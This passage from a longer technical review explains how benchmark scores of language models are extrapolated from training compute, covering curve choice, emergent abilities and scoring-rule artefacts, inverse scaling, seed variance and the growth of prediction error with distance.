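These extrapolations are short. A factor of 6.7 is 0.8 OOMs, and the largest target used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, four OOMs less than Grok 4. Because the method leaves out runs near chance, it also cannot predict scores on a benchmark until some of the small models score clearly above chance. The formula assumes that enough compute would produce a perfect score, which cannot be right for a benchmark with errors in its answer key. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a lower ceiling for such cases.

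### Four curves through three points

A forecast can depend heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, score 20%, 31% and 42% on a benchmark where random guessing scores close to zero. The table shows the results of fitting four different curves to these scores.

| Curve | Fit to the three scores | One OOM further | Five OOMs further |
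|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20, 31, 42 | 53% | 97% |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 100% | 20, 30, 42 | 56% | 91% |
| Direct power law | 20, 31, 42 | 53% | 83% |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 70% | 20, 31, 42 | 52% | 68% |

Every curve comes within about a point of every score, which is less than the sampling noise on a thousand-question test, so the scores are not enough to choose between the curves. Testing a fourth model one OOM beyond the data would not help much, because the predictions there are only four points apart. Five OOMs beyond the data, they are 29 points apart, and soon after that the straight line passes 100%.

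The ceiling makes the biggest difference. The two sigmoids have the same form and fit the scores equally well, but their extrapolations differ by 23 points because one levels off at 70% and the other at 100%. None of the three scores is high enough to show where the levelling off begins. The direct power law also has a ceiling of 100%, but its extrapolation differs by 8 points from that of the sigmoid with the same ceiling because the two curves approach it at different speeds.

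### Curves with bends in them

With each of these four curves, the pace of improvement among small models fixes the pace among large ones. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a curve without this restriction. It consists of several power laws joined by smooth bends, which they call breaks. With one break, the formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

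Here y could be an error rate and x the training compute. The constant a is the level that y approaches as x grows, d is the position of the break, and f sets how gradual the break is. Far below the break, x/d is small and the last factor is close to 1, so y − a is roughly proportional to x^(−c₀). Far above it, the last factor is close to (x/d)^(−c₁), so y − a is roughly proportional to x^(−(c₀ + c₁)). If c₁ is negative and large enough, the error rises again after the break, which a sigmoid or a simple power law cannot reproduce. A curve with one break has six constants, and each further break adds three.

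The curves of real scores often bend. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that many curves stay flat near their starting level before they begin to follow a power law, and that the simplest formulas can't fit this shape because they have no inflection point.

Caballero and colleagues fitted their broken curve and four simpler ones to smaller-scale results, then compared the predictions with larger-scale results they had held back. The broken curve gave the best prediction on 75% of the language tasks and 69% of the image-recognition tasks. A simpler curve that includes the sigmoid as a special case was best on none of the language tasks and 14% of the image tasks. Most of these forecasts covered short distances, though. To show how far the method could reach, they presented extrapolations of slightly more than one OOM.

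In 2023, Caballero made the same point to Lukas Finnveden, who had been projecting benchmark scores with sigmoids. Caballero objected that sigmoids do not extrapolate neural network performance accurately, and recommended the broken curve instead.

Finnveden replied that his data were much too noisy for that. As he understood it, fitting the broken curve would be roughly the same as extending a line through the last few points, and his were too scattered to show where that line should go. As a compromise, he suggested treating the upper half of the S as its own power law and fitting it only to scores above about 50%. This would make sense if how fast models improve on chance is a poor guide to how fast they approach the maximum, which he thought plausible.

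Krajewski and colleagues later compared a broken curve with their power law on much cleaner data, since all their models were trained with one recipe. The average error was 2.5 points for the broken curve and 2.0 for the power law, and each was better on six of the 12 benchmarks. In their other comparison, the broken curve matched the fitted runs more closely, with a typical error of 0.7 points compared with 1.1, but predicted the larger models less well. The power law was generally less sensitive to the cutoff between fitted and predicted runs.

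This supports Finnveden's caution about flexible curves. If four extra constants did not help on average with dozens of runs from one recipe, they are unlikely to help with a handful of published scores from different models. But the result does not support the sigmoid either, because a different curve did best, and the sigmoid did worse than both that curve and the more flexible one when Krajewski and colleagues used it in a two-step projection. A test over 0.8 OOMs also cannot show which curve would be best over five.

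Fitting a flexible curve also cannot detect a break beyond the data. If the break is sharp, with f = 0.1, a model one OOM below it differs from the unbroken curve by less than one part in a billion, which is too small to measure.

### Learning to extrapolate from other training runs

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to extrapolate benchmark scores instead of choosing a formula. They used 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 sets of training text. Tracking 66 benchmarks in each run gave them 9,504 records of how a score changed during training.

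The network takes in a model's scores so far, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Hu and colleagues included the individual probabilities because two models can have the same average loss but predict different tokens poorly. The network gives a median forecast and a range for any later point in the training run.

In the tests, the method used the first 20% of a new run to predict the rest. Its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for sigmoids that Hu and colleagues fitted separately to each benchmark. The sigmoids had the advantage of using the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. About 90% of the improvement came from the flexible model and the record of past scores, and about 10% from the token probabilities.

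The network was also more accurate on unfamiliar models, including some with up to 12 billion parameters and one that was not a pure transformer. The sigmoids' error was about four times as large on these models as on new runs of familiar ones. This may be partly because each sigmoid was fitted to runs on many different training sets, and the findings of Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that no single curve should fit them all. A sigmoid fitted to one developer's ladder would not have this problem.

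The forecast ranges were also nearly right, with 77.6% of the true scores falling inside ranges meant to contain 80%. When Hu and colleagues used the network to predict which of two runs would end with the higher score, it was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the sigmoids.

Going from 20% of a run to the end is a fivefold increase in compute, or 0.7 OOMs. The benchmarks were also all classification tasks, in which the model chooses among given answers, and Hu and colleagues warn that scores may behave differently on tasks where the model must write the answer. The main obstacle to long-range forecasting is that the network needs scores from the beginning of the run it is predicting. A developer can use the network to decide whether to continue a run, but a forecaster has no early scores for a model several OOMs larger than any in existence.

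## Why scores jump, stall or fall while loss improves steadily

On many benchmarks, the scores of small models do not show how the scores of larger models will change, although fitting an S-curve or a power law to them assumes that they do. Some scores have stayed at chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then risen sharply, and others have fallen as models grew, while the loss of the same models improved steadily. Part of this comes from how testers convert a model's probabilities into scores. The rest seems to come from the models themselves, and researchers still disagree about how large that part is.

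### The claim of emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As compute increases, the score stays near chance up to some point and then rises well above chance. On a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then improved sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

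The Word in Context benchmark shows how this can mislead a forecaster. The model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance with one worked example in the prompt. Brown and colleagues suspected the model's design or its training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. A forecaster in 2020 would have seen flat scores across three OOMs and had a plausible reason to expect no improvement. Google later trained PaLM without the suggested change, and its largest version, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scored clearly above chance.

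The compute at which an ability appears depends on how the model is trained. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that Meta's LLaMA-13B beat the full GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, because Meta used more training tokens and filtered its data better. The thresholds above describe the models of 2020 to 2022 and would be far too high for models trained today. Wherever the threshold falls, extrapolating the scores of small models cannot predict an ability that all of them lack.

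### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. Suppose the correct answer is ten tokens long and the model scores a point only if it gets all ten right (exact match). If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it scores the point with probability p¹⁰.

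| Chance of getting each token right | Score if all ten must be right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 70% | 3% | 3.0 |
| 80% | 11% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 35% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% adds 3 points to the score, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 25. A tester who counted wrong tokens instead would see steady progress down the table. Low scores are also hard to measure. A model with 50% per-token accuracy has an 82% chance of getting every question wrong on a 200-question test, which would make it look completely incapable.

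The same arithmetic works in terms of loss. The loss on a token is −ln p, so the score on an answer of n tokens is e raised to the power of −n times the loss. If the loss on these tokens falls as a power law, then

−ln(score) = n × (a power law in model size)

This has the same form as the power law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted directly to benchmark scores, except that it uses parameters where theirs uses compute. The right-hand side is multiplied by the answer's length, so a longer answer moves the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. If the token loss fell by 30% per OOM of compute, a ten-token answer would need about 6.5 OOMs more compute than a one-token answer to reach the same score.

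Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Scores jumped when answers were graded by exact match. The same outputs improved smoothly with model size when graded by how many tokens had to be changed, added or deleted to correct each answer. The researchers also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model answered some exactly right. Scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

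They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks and the source of many claims of emergence. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and the usual all-or-nothing marking of multiple-choice questions. This is weak evidence by itself, because these are also among the most common ways to score any test. Better evidence came from rescoring the same outputs. On tasks where the LaMDA models had jumped, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal value, 100% for the correct answer and 0% for the others. The researchers also created jumps on purpose. Image classifiers that improved smoothly seemed to acquire an ability suddenly when they got credit only for labeling several images in a row without a mistake.

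Chance is another possible cause of apparent jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about ten model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations. Someone searching through them would find a few jumps even if none were real.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claim only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, and allow that language models may have real ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already warned that exact match can hide gradual progress. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, it found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among models that scored near chance. But the loss did not predict the scale at which scores would rise sharply, and many of the jumps were on classification tasks, which do not require a model to get a string of tokens right.

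A forecaster also can't always switch to a smoother metric. Someone who wants to know when a model will add numbers reliably needs the exact-match score, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The forecaster can extrapolate the smoother metric, but must then convert the result into an exact-match score.

### Wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

For multiple-choice questions, that conversion is the hard part. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues studied it using five families of public models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed each question from the model's raw probabilities to the final score, and at every step calculated how strongly the result correlated with training compute within each model family. A correlation of 1 means that the result improves every time compute increases.

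The table lists the steps for ARC-Challenge in order, starting from the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the text of the right answer). The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

| Quantity measured for each question | Share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the right answer | about 90% |
| Probability of the right answer among all continuations | about 90% |
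| Probability of the right answer among the listed options | about 40% |
| Brier score | about 40% |
| Mark (right or wrong) | lower still |

Undoing the logarithm does not change the correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. Nearly all of the drop in correlation occurs when the tester restricts the probabilities to the listed options, because the result then also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

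In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right answer on a four-option question. Its answer is scored correct if it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over the wrong options, but not if it puts all of it on one. Only a probability above 0.5 guarantees a correct score. Scaling laws predict the probability of the right answer fairly well, but they don't predict how the model will divide the rest.

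On several benchmarks, larger models gave more probability to both the right answer and the wrong ones, presumably because they had learned what a plausible answer looks like. For any given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. That variation is enough to make scores jump, stall or fall while loss improves steadily. Suppose that three models of increasing size give the right answer to a question probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, so that its log-likelihood rises by the same amount at each step. If the most probable wrong option gets 0.002, 0.02 and 0.05, the first two models score zero on the question and the third scores one. If it gets 0.0005, 0.02 and 0.2, the first model scores one and the other two score zero.

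Averaging over a benchmark's questions doesn't remove the problem. When probability shifts from one wrong option to another, it can make the model lose a mark or make no difference, depending on whether either option was close in probability to the right one, so the shifts don't cancel out. Using the Brier score doesn't remove the problem either, although it smoothed out LaMDA's jumps in 2023. The average Brier score can change smoothly with scale and still depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers, for which no scaling law exists.

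The final drop, from the Brier score to the mark, is partly a statistical effect. A mark has only two values, which limits how strongly it can correlate with compute. If only the largest of the seven Cerebras-GPT models answers a question correctly, the rank correlation is 0.61, even though marks never fall as compute rises. This effect does not explain the fall from 90% to 40%, because the quantities before and after it are both continuous.

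Schaeffer and colleagues measured correlations and did not back-test any forecasts. They suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option of every question, which might show in advance when the right answer will become the model's top choice. They did not test whether such trends extrapolate.

### Loss thresholds

Du and colleagues, at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, found jumps that remained after a change of metric. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. At the same loss, models of different sizes got nearly the same scores. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and GSM8K math word problems in English and in Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to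 climb. They also trained 28 smaller models to confirm the pattern.

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold, then rose. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement does not reflect ability. On a four-option question, a model that assigns 25% to every option gets a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. A model that assigns 100% to a randomly chosen option averages 1.5. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by spreading its probability evenly, without getting better at identifying the correct answer. None of the models scored better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

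This weakens the argument from smooth Brier curves, but it does not prove that all four thresholds are real. Du and colleagues did not rescore GSM8K, where models must write out the exact answer, so the scoring rule could still explain that threshold. The question format seems unlikely to explain the one on MMLU. Small models often answer lettered questions at random, but RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think MMLU behaves differently because it is harder. It requires knowledge from school, university and professional exams, while RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer.

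A loss threshold would be very useful to forecasters, because loss is the easiest quantity to predict. But nobody can locate the threshold until some model has crossed it, and the value of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) that Du and colleagues used.

Even if we knew the loss at which a score jumps, uncertainty about irreducible loss would leave us unsure how much compute the jump would take. Reaching a loss of 1.9 would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with Hoffmann's printed constants, but 15 times as much with the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

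### Training runs that differ only by chance

Plots of score against compute usually show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models at each size, varying only the random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples.

In one experiment, researchers trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the scores fell into two clusters. Runs that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers scored well, the others scored badly, and few fell in between. When the researchers plotted scores against model size for a single seed, some seeds gave curves that jumped and others gave curves that rose almost in a straight line, although the data and settings were the same.

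The chance of success changed gradually with size. Suppose that successful runs score 80% and failed runs score zero, and that the chance of success at four sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises steadily, from 16% to 32%, 48% and 64%. Someone who trains one model at each size will see only scores of zero or 80%, and will probably conclude that the ability appeared suddenly at the first size that succeeded. The true minimum size may be much smaller. In the addition experiment, successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads (components that relate tokens to one another) per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded.

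Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. The results still formed two clusters, so the clusters did not come from exact match.

They also ran a version of the experiment on real language models. Training a large model dozens of times would cost too much, so they took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each share of MMLU questions in the mixture. With a 5% share, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero. With a 10% share, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter models already reached that level with a 10% share.

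The group near zero had failed to answer in the required format, so this jump concerns a rather shallow skill. Eighty repairs of one trained model are also less varied than 80 models trained from scratch, and nobody knows how common such clusters are in frontier models. Where they do occur, a forecast should give the probability of each cluster rather than a single score. With a 60% chance of success in the example above, the best forecast would be a 60% chance of scoring about 80% and a 40% chance of scoring about zero. Almost no run would score the average of 48%.

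Studies that do not use benchmarks have also found evidence of abrupt change. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found simultaneous, sudden shifts in several continuous measures, such as the length of the words a model produces and the range of its vocabulary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. It cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. However, many of these changes occurred during a single training run, and they need not appear as jumps between finished models of different sizes.

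### Scores that fall before they rise

On some tasks, larger models do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues organised a contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find such tasks, and gave awards to eleven of more than 80 entries. Across these eleven tasks, scores fell as models grew in several model families, the widest of which spanned 42 million to 280 billion parameters.

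Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM on the same tasks. Its largest version used about 4.5 times as much compute as Chinchilla, the largest training run in the contest. Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. Scores improved throughout on one task, and fell and then rose on the other six. Those six included Hindsight Neglect, which GPT-4 later answered almost perfectly. A decline that had lasted several OOMs in other model families reversed within 0.65 OOMs.

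Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. In one of the eleven, the model is instructed to treat "998+109" as text and give its first digit. The right answer is 9, but a model that adds the numbers gets 1,107 and answers 1. A small model can only guess, while a medium-sized one can do the sum and so does worse than guessing. A large enough model should notice the instruction and ignore the sum, although even the largest PaLM had not recovered on this task. Wei and colleagues call the explanation speculative and did not test it.

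The recovery was also incomplete, since on several of the U-shaped tasks the largest PaLM was still no better than the smallest. Because there were only four sizes of PaLM, the upturn on a task can depend on a single model. With one worked example in the prompt, the four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling became flat or U-shaped.

A sigmoid or a simple power law would have missed these reversals. The broken power law of Caballero and colleagues would also have missed them unless it was fitted to data from beyond the turning point.

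### How common irregular scaling is

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often benchmark scores follow a simple curve. They used the models that Gadre and colleagues had trained and all 46 benchmarks, including those left out of the 17-task average. They called a benchmark predictable if its score lay close to a straight line after an exponential transformation of the loss, the form Gadre and colleagues had used. Only 18 of the 46 benchmarks (39%) were predictable.

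They sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

- **Inverse:** the score gets worse as the loss improves.
- **Nonmonotonic:** the score changes direction along the way.
- **Noisy:** the score improves overall, but with a lot of scatter around the trend.
- **Trendless:** the score has no visible relationship with the loss.
- **Breakthrough:** the score stays flat and then climbs steeply, more like a sigmoid.

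The 39% figure depends on which models the paper used and on what it counts as following the formula. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters and most were much smaller, so some benchmarks may look trendless because every model was guessing. Breakthrough benchmarks count as failures even though a sigmoid fits them better, because one cannot extrapolate a sigmoid well from its flat part. The paper also sets no numerical limit for how close to the line a score must be, so a different team might have counted 15 or 25 benchmarks as following the formula. Even so, many established benchmarks, including some in common use, clearly did not follow it.

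A benchmark's trend can also depend on which text researchers use to measure loss. To compare models trained on different data, they need to measure loss on the same text. Lourie, Hu and Cho tried two texts, C4 (the collection of web pages) and a collection of code in 100 programming languages. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another public data set. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a scene, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at any given loss. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in the form of a conversation, the RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss when it was measured on C4, and the C4 models scored higher when it was measured on code.

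Both plots show the same benchmark scores. Changing the text only moved each model along the horizontal axis, but it moved the two groups by different amounts because models trained on different data predict different texts well. A forecaster using a two-step projection to choose training data could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same models, depending on the text.

The researcher's testing procedure matters too. Magnusson and colleagues had independently trained models and tested them on ten of the same benchmarks as Gadre and colleagues. To compare the trends, Lourie, Hu and Cho measured the loss on C4 of 200 checkpoints from Magnusson and colleagues, ranging from 20 million to 1 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, the score changed direction in the data of Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in those of Magnusson and colleagues. The two teams had used different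 model designs and prompts, and Gadre and colleagues' version of the test had fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the models of Magnusson and colleagues covered too narrow a range of loss to show the trend that appeared in the other data. On MMLU, both sets of models improved, but the curves differed in shape and noise.

Lourie, Hu and Cho trained no models of their own, and the two projects they relied on may share biases they did not notice. They also limit their conclusion to current practice. They think scaling laws for benchmarks might improve, just as training neural networks was once hard but became routine as researchers learned how to set them up.

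Defenders of benchmark forecasting usually argue that averages are steadier than single scores. Gadre and colleagues predicted their 17-task average to within a point, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that Epoch AI also found aggregate performance easier to predict than individual tasks. If ten benchmarks each jump from 0% to 80%, each at a different scale, their average rises in ten steps of 8 points. An average can therefore be smooth even when no single benchmark is, provided that the jumps do not coincide.

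For the same reason, an accurate forecast of the average is of little use for predicting any particular ability. Even with a forecast correct to the percentage point, we might not know whether the next benchmark to jump will be arithmetic or reading comprehension. The 17-task average also left out most of the tasks that might jump late.

### Seeing a jump coming

According to Schaeffer et al., Epoch AI, Du et al. and Gadre et al. had earlier concluded that nobody can reliably predict scores on a benchmark until some models score above chance on it. If they are right, a forecaster needs a way to detect progress before scores rise above chance.

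One way is to measure very small success rates. The table continues the ten-token example. It starts from a model with a 50% chance of getting each token right and assumes that the loss on those tokens falls by 30% with every OOM of compute.

| OOMs of compute above the starting model | Score | Correct answers expected in 200 attempts | In 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 10 |
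| 1 | 0.8% | 1.6 | 78 |
| 2 | 3.4% | 6.7 | 335 |
| 3 | 9.3% | 19 | 928 |
| 5 | 31% | 62 | 3,119 |

With 200 attempts, the first two models are hard to tell apart, and the ability seems to emerge at the third or fourth. The first two differ clearly with 10,000 attempts, so a forecaster could fit the power law to them and predict the rest. The prediction would be rough, because an error of one standard deviation in the first measurement would move the forecast for the last row from 31% to about 25% or 39%. The prediction would also be right only if the loss on those tokens kept falling at the same rate.

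Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. As Schaeffer and colleagues summarise it, the method can measure success rates to any precision on tasks where the model writes its own answer. It takes a lot of compute and requires a way to check each answer, so it suits arithmetic and programming but not essays.

Guessing hides small improvements on multiple-choice tests. A tester would need about 30,000 different questions to distinguish a score of 25.5% from the 25% expected from guessing, with a margin of two standard errors. MMLU has about 14,000. Repeating the same questions would not help, because the model's probabilities for a given prompt don't change.

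Another way is to train a small model directly on the task, to see whether it can learn the ability. The Qwen experiments of Zhao and colleagues suggest that this can make a jump appear in smaller models, since raising the share of MMLU questions from 10% to more than 20% helped the smaller models as much as tripling their size. A developer could use such a test to preview a skill that a somewhat larger model would learn from ordinary training. But a threefold difference in size is only half an OOM in parameters, and the experiment covered one benchmark and a skill that the original Qwen models already had.

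## How prediction error grows with distance

Even when a benchmark score rises smoothly, it gets harder to predict as the target model gets larger. Part of the error comes from noise in the small models' scores, and a textbook formula gives its size. The rest comes from fitting the wrong curve, and researchers can measure this part only by testing forecasts on models that already exist. Most of these tests cover one to three orders of magnitude of compute, and their average errors range from under 1 point to 13 points.

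### Noise in a fitted line

Suppose a forecaster plots the scores of n models against x, the base-10 logarithm of their training compute, and draws the best-fitting straight line. At a distant point x*, the standard error of the line is

s × √(1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Sxx)

Here s is the typical scatter of the scores around the line, x̄ is the average of the n values of x, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from x̄. The first term under the root reflects uncertainty about the height of the line, and the second uncertainty about its slope. The effect of an error in the slope is zero at x̄ and grows in proportion to the distance from x̄.

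With five models one OOM apart, Sxx is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. If the scatter is 3 points, the formula gives these errors:

| Position on the line | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| At the middle model | 1.3 |
| At the largest model | 2.3 |
| 1 OOM beyond the largest | 3.1 |
| 2 OOMs beyond | 4.0 |
| 3 OOMs beyond | 4.9 |
| 5 OOMs beyond | 6.8 |

For an extrapolation of five orders of magnitude, the standard error is 6.8 points. Because five scores give a poor estimate of the scatter, a 95% range extends about 3.2 standard errors each way instead of the usual 2, or 22 points.

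The standard error depends heavily on the range of compute that the models cover. If the five models were half an OOM apart, the standard error five OOMs beyond the largest would be 11.5 points instead of 6.8. Training a second model at each of the original five sizes would lower the 6.8 to 4.8. Adding a single model one OOM larger than the original largest would reduce the error at the same target equally, but would take about nine times as much compute.

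Errors at some model sizes also affect the forecast more than errors at others. Lourie and colleagues treat a scaling law as roughly a regression line on logarithmic axes and work out how an error at each size changes the prediction. In the five-model example, overestimating the largest model's score by 3 points raises the forecast five OOMs out by 4.8 points. The same error lowers the forecast by 3.6 points at the smallest model and raises it by only 0.6 at the middle one. They therefore suggest tolerating larger errors at sizes near the middle and doing many tuning runs at the smallest size, where each run takes little compute, but they have not yet tested this plan.

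A ladder can also cover too narrow a range of token-to-parameter ratios. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, point out that many researchers train all their small models at one fixed ratio. The parameter and data terms of the loss formula then shrink at nearly the same rate, because their exponents are nearly equal, and the fit can barely separate them. A forecast for a larger model with the same ratio may still be good, but a forecast for a model with ten times as many tokens per parameter depends on how much each term contributes to the loss, which these runs do not show.

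### The wrong curve

The standard error formula assumes that the scores would lie exactly on a straight line if there were no noise. Suppose instead that they follow an S-curve exactly:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6(x − 5)))

where x is the number of OOMs above the smallest model. The five models score 5%, 8%, 14%, 23% and 35%. A straight line fitted to these scores leaves a scatter of 3.2 points, which a forecaster could easily mistake for noise. Five OOMs beyond the largest model, the line predicts 71% with a standard error of 7 points, but the true score is 92%. Training fifty models over the same range would bring the calculated standard error below 2 points, while the actual error would stay above 20.

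In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe the same problem in forecasts of loss. The usual confidence intervals assume that the formula is right and that the errors follow a bell curve. Beyond the range of compute used in the fit, these intervals contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level.

### What a back-test can show

A back-test measures the combined error from noise and from using the wrong curve. Repeating it with the fit restricted to smaller and smaller models shows how that error changes with extrapolation distance.

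Prediction error is hardest to test fairly at the longest distances. To predict a target from four orders of magnitude away, a researcher can use only the smallest models, which often score near chance. A large error may then come as much from these uninformative scores as from distance.

Back-tests can understate prediction error because researchers usually know the target's score before they choose a curve, and they often test benchmarks on which progress has been smooth. In the 2025 count by Lourie and colleagues, only 18 of 46 benchmarks followed a simple curve, so a back-test limited to benchmarks that do is weak evidence about the others.

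Marin, an open project that trains language models, avoided hindsight by publishing a loss forecast for the largest model in its Delphi ladder before training it. That model has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOP to train. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description page of a smaller model in the ladder, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the training run. This is strong evidence that loss can be forecast over about 2.5 OOMs, but forecasting a benchmark score requires a further step.

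### Averages and single tasks

Epoch AI's 2023 back-test of its two-step projection spanned five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI put its 36 model sizes from 11 architectures on one scale by converting each model's estimated loss into the compute that an optimally trained model would need to reach it. It chose S-curves with few constants because most tasks had only tens of data points.

Predictions one order of magnitude of compute ahead were off by an average of 6 points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. The error grew gradually with distance. Some of the error probably comes from differences between architectures and training data, which a developer can avoid by training models of every size with the same recipe.

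Individual tasks were less predictable. The error was below 10% on more than half of them but much larger on some, especially those scored by multiple choice. The errors had a fat tail, meaning that very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. The forecasts still clearly beat chance and a simple baseline that used each task's average score.

The 6-point error applies only where the smaller models have already begun to improve, because Epoch AI could not use low-scoring models alone to predict steep rises far ahead.

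### Answers the model must write

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far ahead one can predict scores when models write out their own answers. They used Pythia, a public family of eight models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with checkpoints that span about five OOMs of compute. The models tried to solve 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. The score was the chance of getting at least one correct answer in k attempts, and the researchers fitted

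−ln(score) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

separately for each k. This is the power law that Krajewski and colleagues used, with an added constant E₀ that limits the score to e^(−E₀).

The target was the largest Pythia model, trained with 2.16 × 10²² FLOP. On GSM8K, forecasts for 1 and 100 attempts were useful only when the fit included checkpoints within about 2 orders of magnitude of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed checkpoints within about 1.5 orders of magnitude. When the fit used only checkpoints with less compute than this, the errors were larger and the fitted constants were unreliable.

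With checkpoints close enough to the target, the error for 1 and 100 attempts levelled off at about 10% of −ln(score). An error of that size means predicting 47% or 54% when the true score is 50%, and 1.4% or 3.0% when it is 2%. The percentage errors for 10,000 attempts were larger, but GSM8K scores approach 100% with that many attempts, which makes −ln(score) tiny. For example, predicting 98% when the true score is 99% would be an error of about 100%.

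The fitted values of E₀ show why such laws are unsafe over long distances. For a single attempt, E₀ was about 2, which implies that Pythia could never score above about 14% on GSM8K with any amount of compute. Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a law with separate terms for parameters and tokens. It matched the data more closely overall, but its E₀ was 3.87, which lowers the maximum score to 2%. The two laws predicted the target about equally well, but their predictions for much larger models differ widely. Marin's 10²³ FLOP model, with about five times the compute of the largest Pythia, scored 25.9%. It had a different recipe, so its score does not disprove either maximum for Pythia, but it does show that neither can be used to forecast the scores of language models in general.

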